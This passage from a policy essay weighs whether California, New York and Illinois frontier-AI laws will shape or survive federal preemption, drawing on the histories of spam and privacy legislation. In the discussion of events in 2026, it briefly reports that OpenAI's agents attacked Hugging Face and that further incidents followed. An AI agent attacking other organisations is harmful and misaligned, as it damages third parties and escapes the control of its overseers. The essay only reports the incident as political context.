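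The clauses do nothing under a federal ceiling, because the state has no duty left to enforce, but they do weaken the case for a ceiling. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored both bills, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws." A company that could satisfy all three states through one federal rule would face much less of a patchwork. That would happen only if the states used the clauses, and no official has to designate a federal rule just because it exists.

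### Spam in 2003

Congress has dealt before with a subject on which many states had already legislated, unsolicited commercial email. Nevada passed the first state law on it in 1997, and more than thirty states had one by late 2003. California's, signed that September, was among the strictest. It would have required advertisers to have a recipient's consent or an existing business relationship with them, and would have let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

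The CAN-SPAM Act took effect that same day, and California's ban never took effect. The federal law lets companies send advertising emails until the recipient asks them to stop, an approach closer to the typical state law than to California's. It overrides any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except rules against falsity or deception. State attorneys general can enforce parts of it, but ordinary recipients cannot sue.

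Dozens of state laws therefore failed to produce a floor, and they even gave Congress a reason to remove them. In the Act's findings, Congress blamed the states' differing standards. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so a law-abiding company couldn't tell which state's rule applied. The Senate had passed its version 97 to 0, and the House passed the bill 392 to 5. Evidently, few members voted against the bill to protect their own state's law.

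Frontier developers can't make the same complaint, because the three frontier laws don't impose conflicting duties and each applies to companies whose identity and location are well known. Copying helps the states, since identical wording leaves Congress less confusion to fix. But it also makes the laws easier to remove. All three cover frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois's also covers audits, so Section 9 could target them with one short list of subjects.

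### Privacy in 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to passing than any earlier comprehensive privacy bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, with both no votes coming from California Democrats. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws. Five states had passed comprehensive ones by then, and California's privacy agency opposed the bill. In September, Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, said the bill didn't guarantee the same protections as her state's law. It never reached the House floor.

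The sponsors of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act tried to win over the states with the strongest privacy laws by making concessions to them. The bill preserved Illinois's biometric privacy law and Californians' right to sue over data breaches, and it let California's privacy agency enforce the federal act. It did not exempt Virginia's and Utah's lighter comprehensive laws. This is fairly good evidence for Wisor's view that strong state laws influence federal bargaining, and it suggests that copies of a light law have much less influence.

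A second attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act, collapsed in June 2024 when House Republicans cancelled a committee session minutes before it was due to begin. Preemption was again in dispute, and California's agency objected again. But Republican leaders also objected to letting individuals sue, among other things, and civil rights groups had withdrawn their support after the sponsors cut the bill's anti-discrimination section. By then, the number of states with comprehensive privacy laws had grown to nearly twenty, but their spread didn't lead Congress to pass a federal one.

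The spam and privacy cases differ in ways that matter for frontier AI. Congress overrode California's spam law before anyone had used it, but Californians had been using their privacy rights since 2020. Business groups agreed on the spam bill, but they disagreed with one another and with consumer advocates over the privacy bills. The most important difference is that in 2022 the Speaker of the House was from California, the state with the most to lose from a federal override.

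SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, which makes it more like California's privacy law. But it gives the public no right they would notice losing, so few voters would write to Congress about it. The laws in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. Large developers mostly want one national standard, as the email marketers did. If industry and enough safety advocates agreed on a bill like FRONTIER, Congress might pass it as easily as it passed CAN-SPAM.

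### Whether state laws changed the federal bills

Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency provisions came almost verbatim from California's SB 53, and Trahan's office wrote that the draft would make the leading state laws nationwide standards. But Congress needed only one state law to copy from, and New York's near copy of SB 53 contributed little new text.

Illinois is more likely to have changed the substance of the federal draft. Before its legislature passed SB 315, Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer argued that, because of Illinois, any federal deal would have to include at least audits, and the June draft, which appeared about a week later, included them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) also notes that the draft followed the Illinois bill. But the draft is 269 pages long,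 too much to write in a week, and its sponsors had been negotiating for months. Its licensed verifiers also resemble those in California's SB 813, which was then still a bill. Illinois probably made it harder to leave audits out, even if the idea of including them came first.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April is another possible explanation, besides Illinois's actions, for the rise in demand for federal rules that spring. The model could find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier ones, and Trahan has written that it moved her to support the bill. The White House also responded by setting up voluntary government reviews of new models. Demand would have risen even if New York and Illinois had done nothing.

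The change from ceilings to floors is even harder to credit to the states. All three state laws had been on the books since early July. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft came later and proposed to override state law. By 19 November the SAFE AI Act outline proposed not to, though no other state had passed a frontier law in between. Other events may explain the change. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Houchin cited the attack as a reason for transparency in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Further incidents followed, and Jacobs and Beyer both referred to them in November. On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, which made it less likely that a bill Democratic leaders disliked would pass. The outline's sponsors may also have believed in floors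 all along.

Members of Congress have not reliably defended their own states' frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois hold 95 of the 435 House seats, about 22 per cent. Two of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, Obernolte and the Democrat Scott Peters, represent California and proposed to override its law. None of the sponsors of either bill comes from New York or Illinois. Maloy wants to protect state authority although her state, Utah, has no frontier law. A member's party and own view of AI seem to matter more than whether the home state has a frontier law.

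The frontier laws have also lost allies. The moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 threatened every kind of state AI law, so child-safety campaigners and musicians were on the same side as people worried about bioweapons. Narrowing the FRONTIER Act spared most of the other laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now backs the bill. Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, published a letter to congressional leaders that opposed the June draft and asked for "a strong federal floor" on which states could build. The letter's signatories include unions and groups for abuse survivors, and the narrower bill largely leaves their main concerns to the states. With fewer outside allies, the frontier laws depend more on states that care about catastrophic risk in particular.

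New York's law might affect Congress regardless of its text, because Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, represents part of Brooklyn. His party takes control of the House in January. If he becomes Speaker and wants to protect his state's law, he could decline to hold a floor vote on a bill that bars stricter state rules, as Pelosi did in 2022. He might do the same for California's law even if New York had none, since Democratic leaders were already unhappy with Trahan's negotiations in the spring.

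Blocking a federal law that limits what states can require of AI developers is easier than passing one that sets a minimum standard. President Trump would have to sign any bill, and his administration has wanted to override state AI laws since 2025. Unless he changes his mind or another serious incident forces an agreement, Congress may pass no frontier AI law in 2027, which would leave all three state laws in force.
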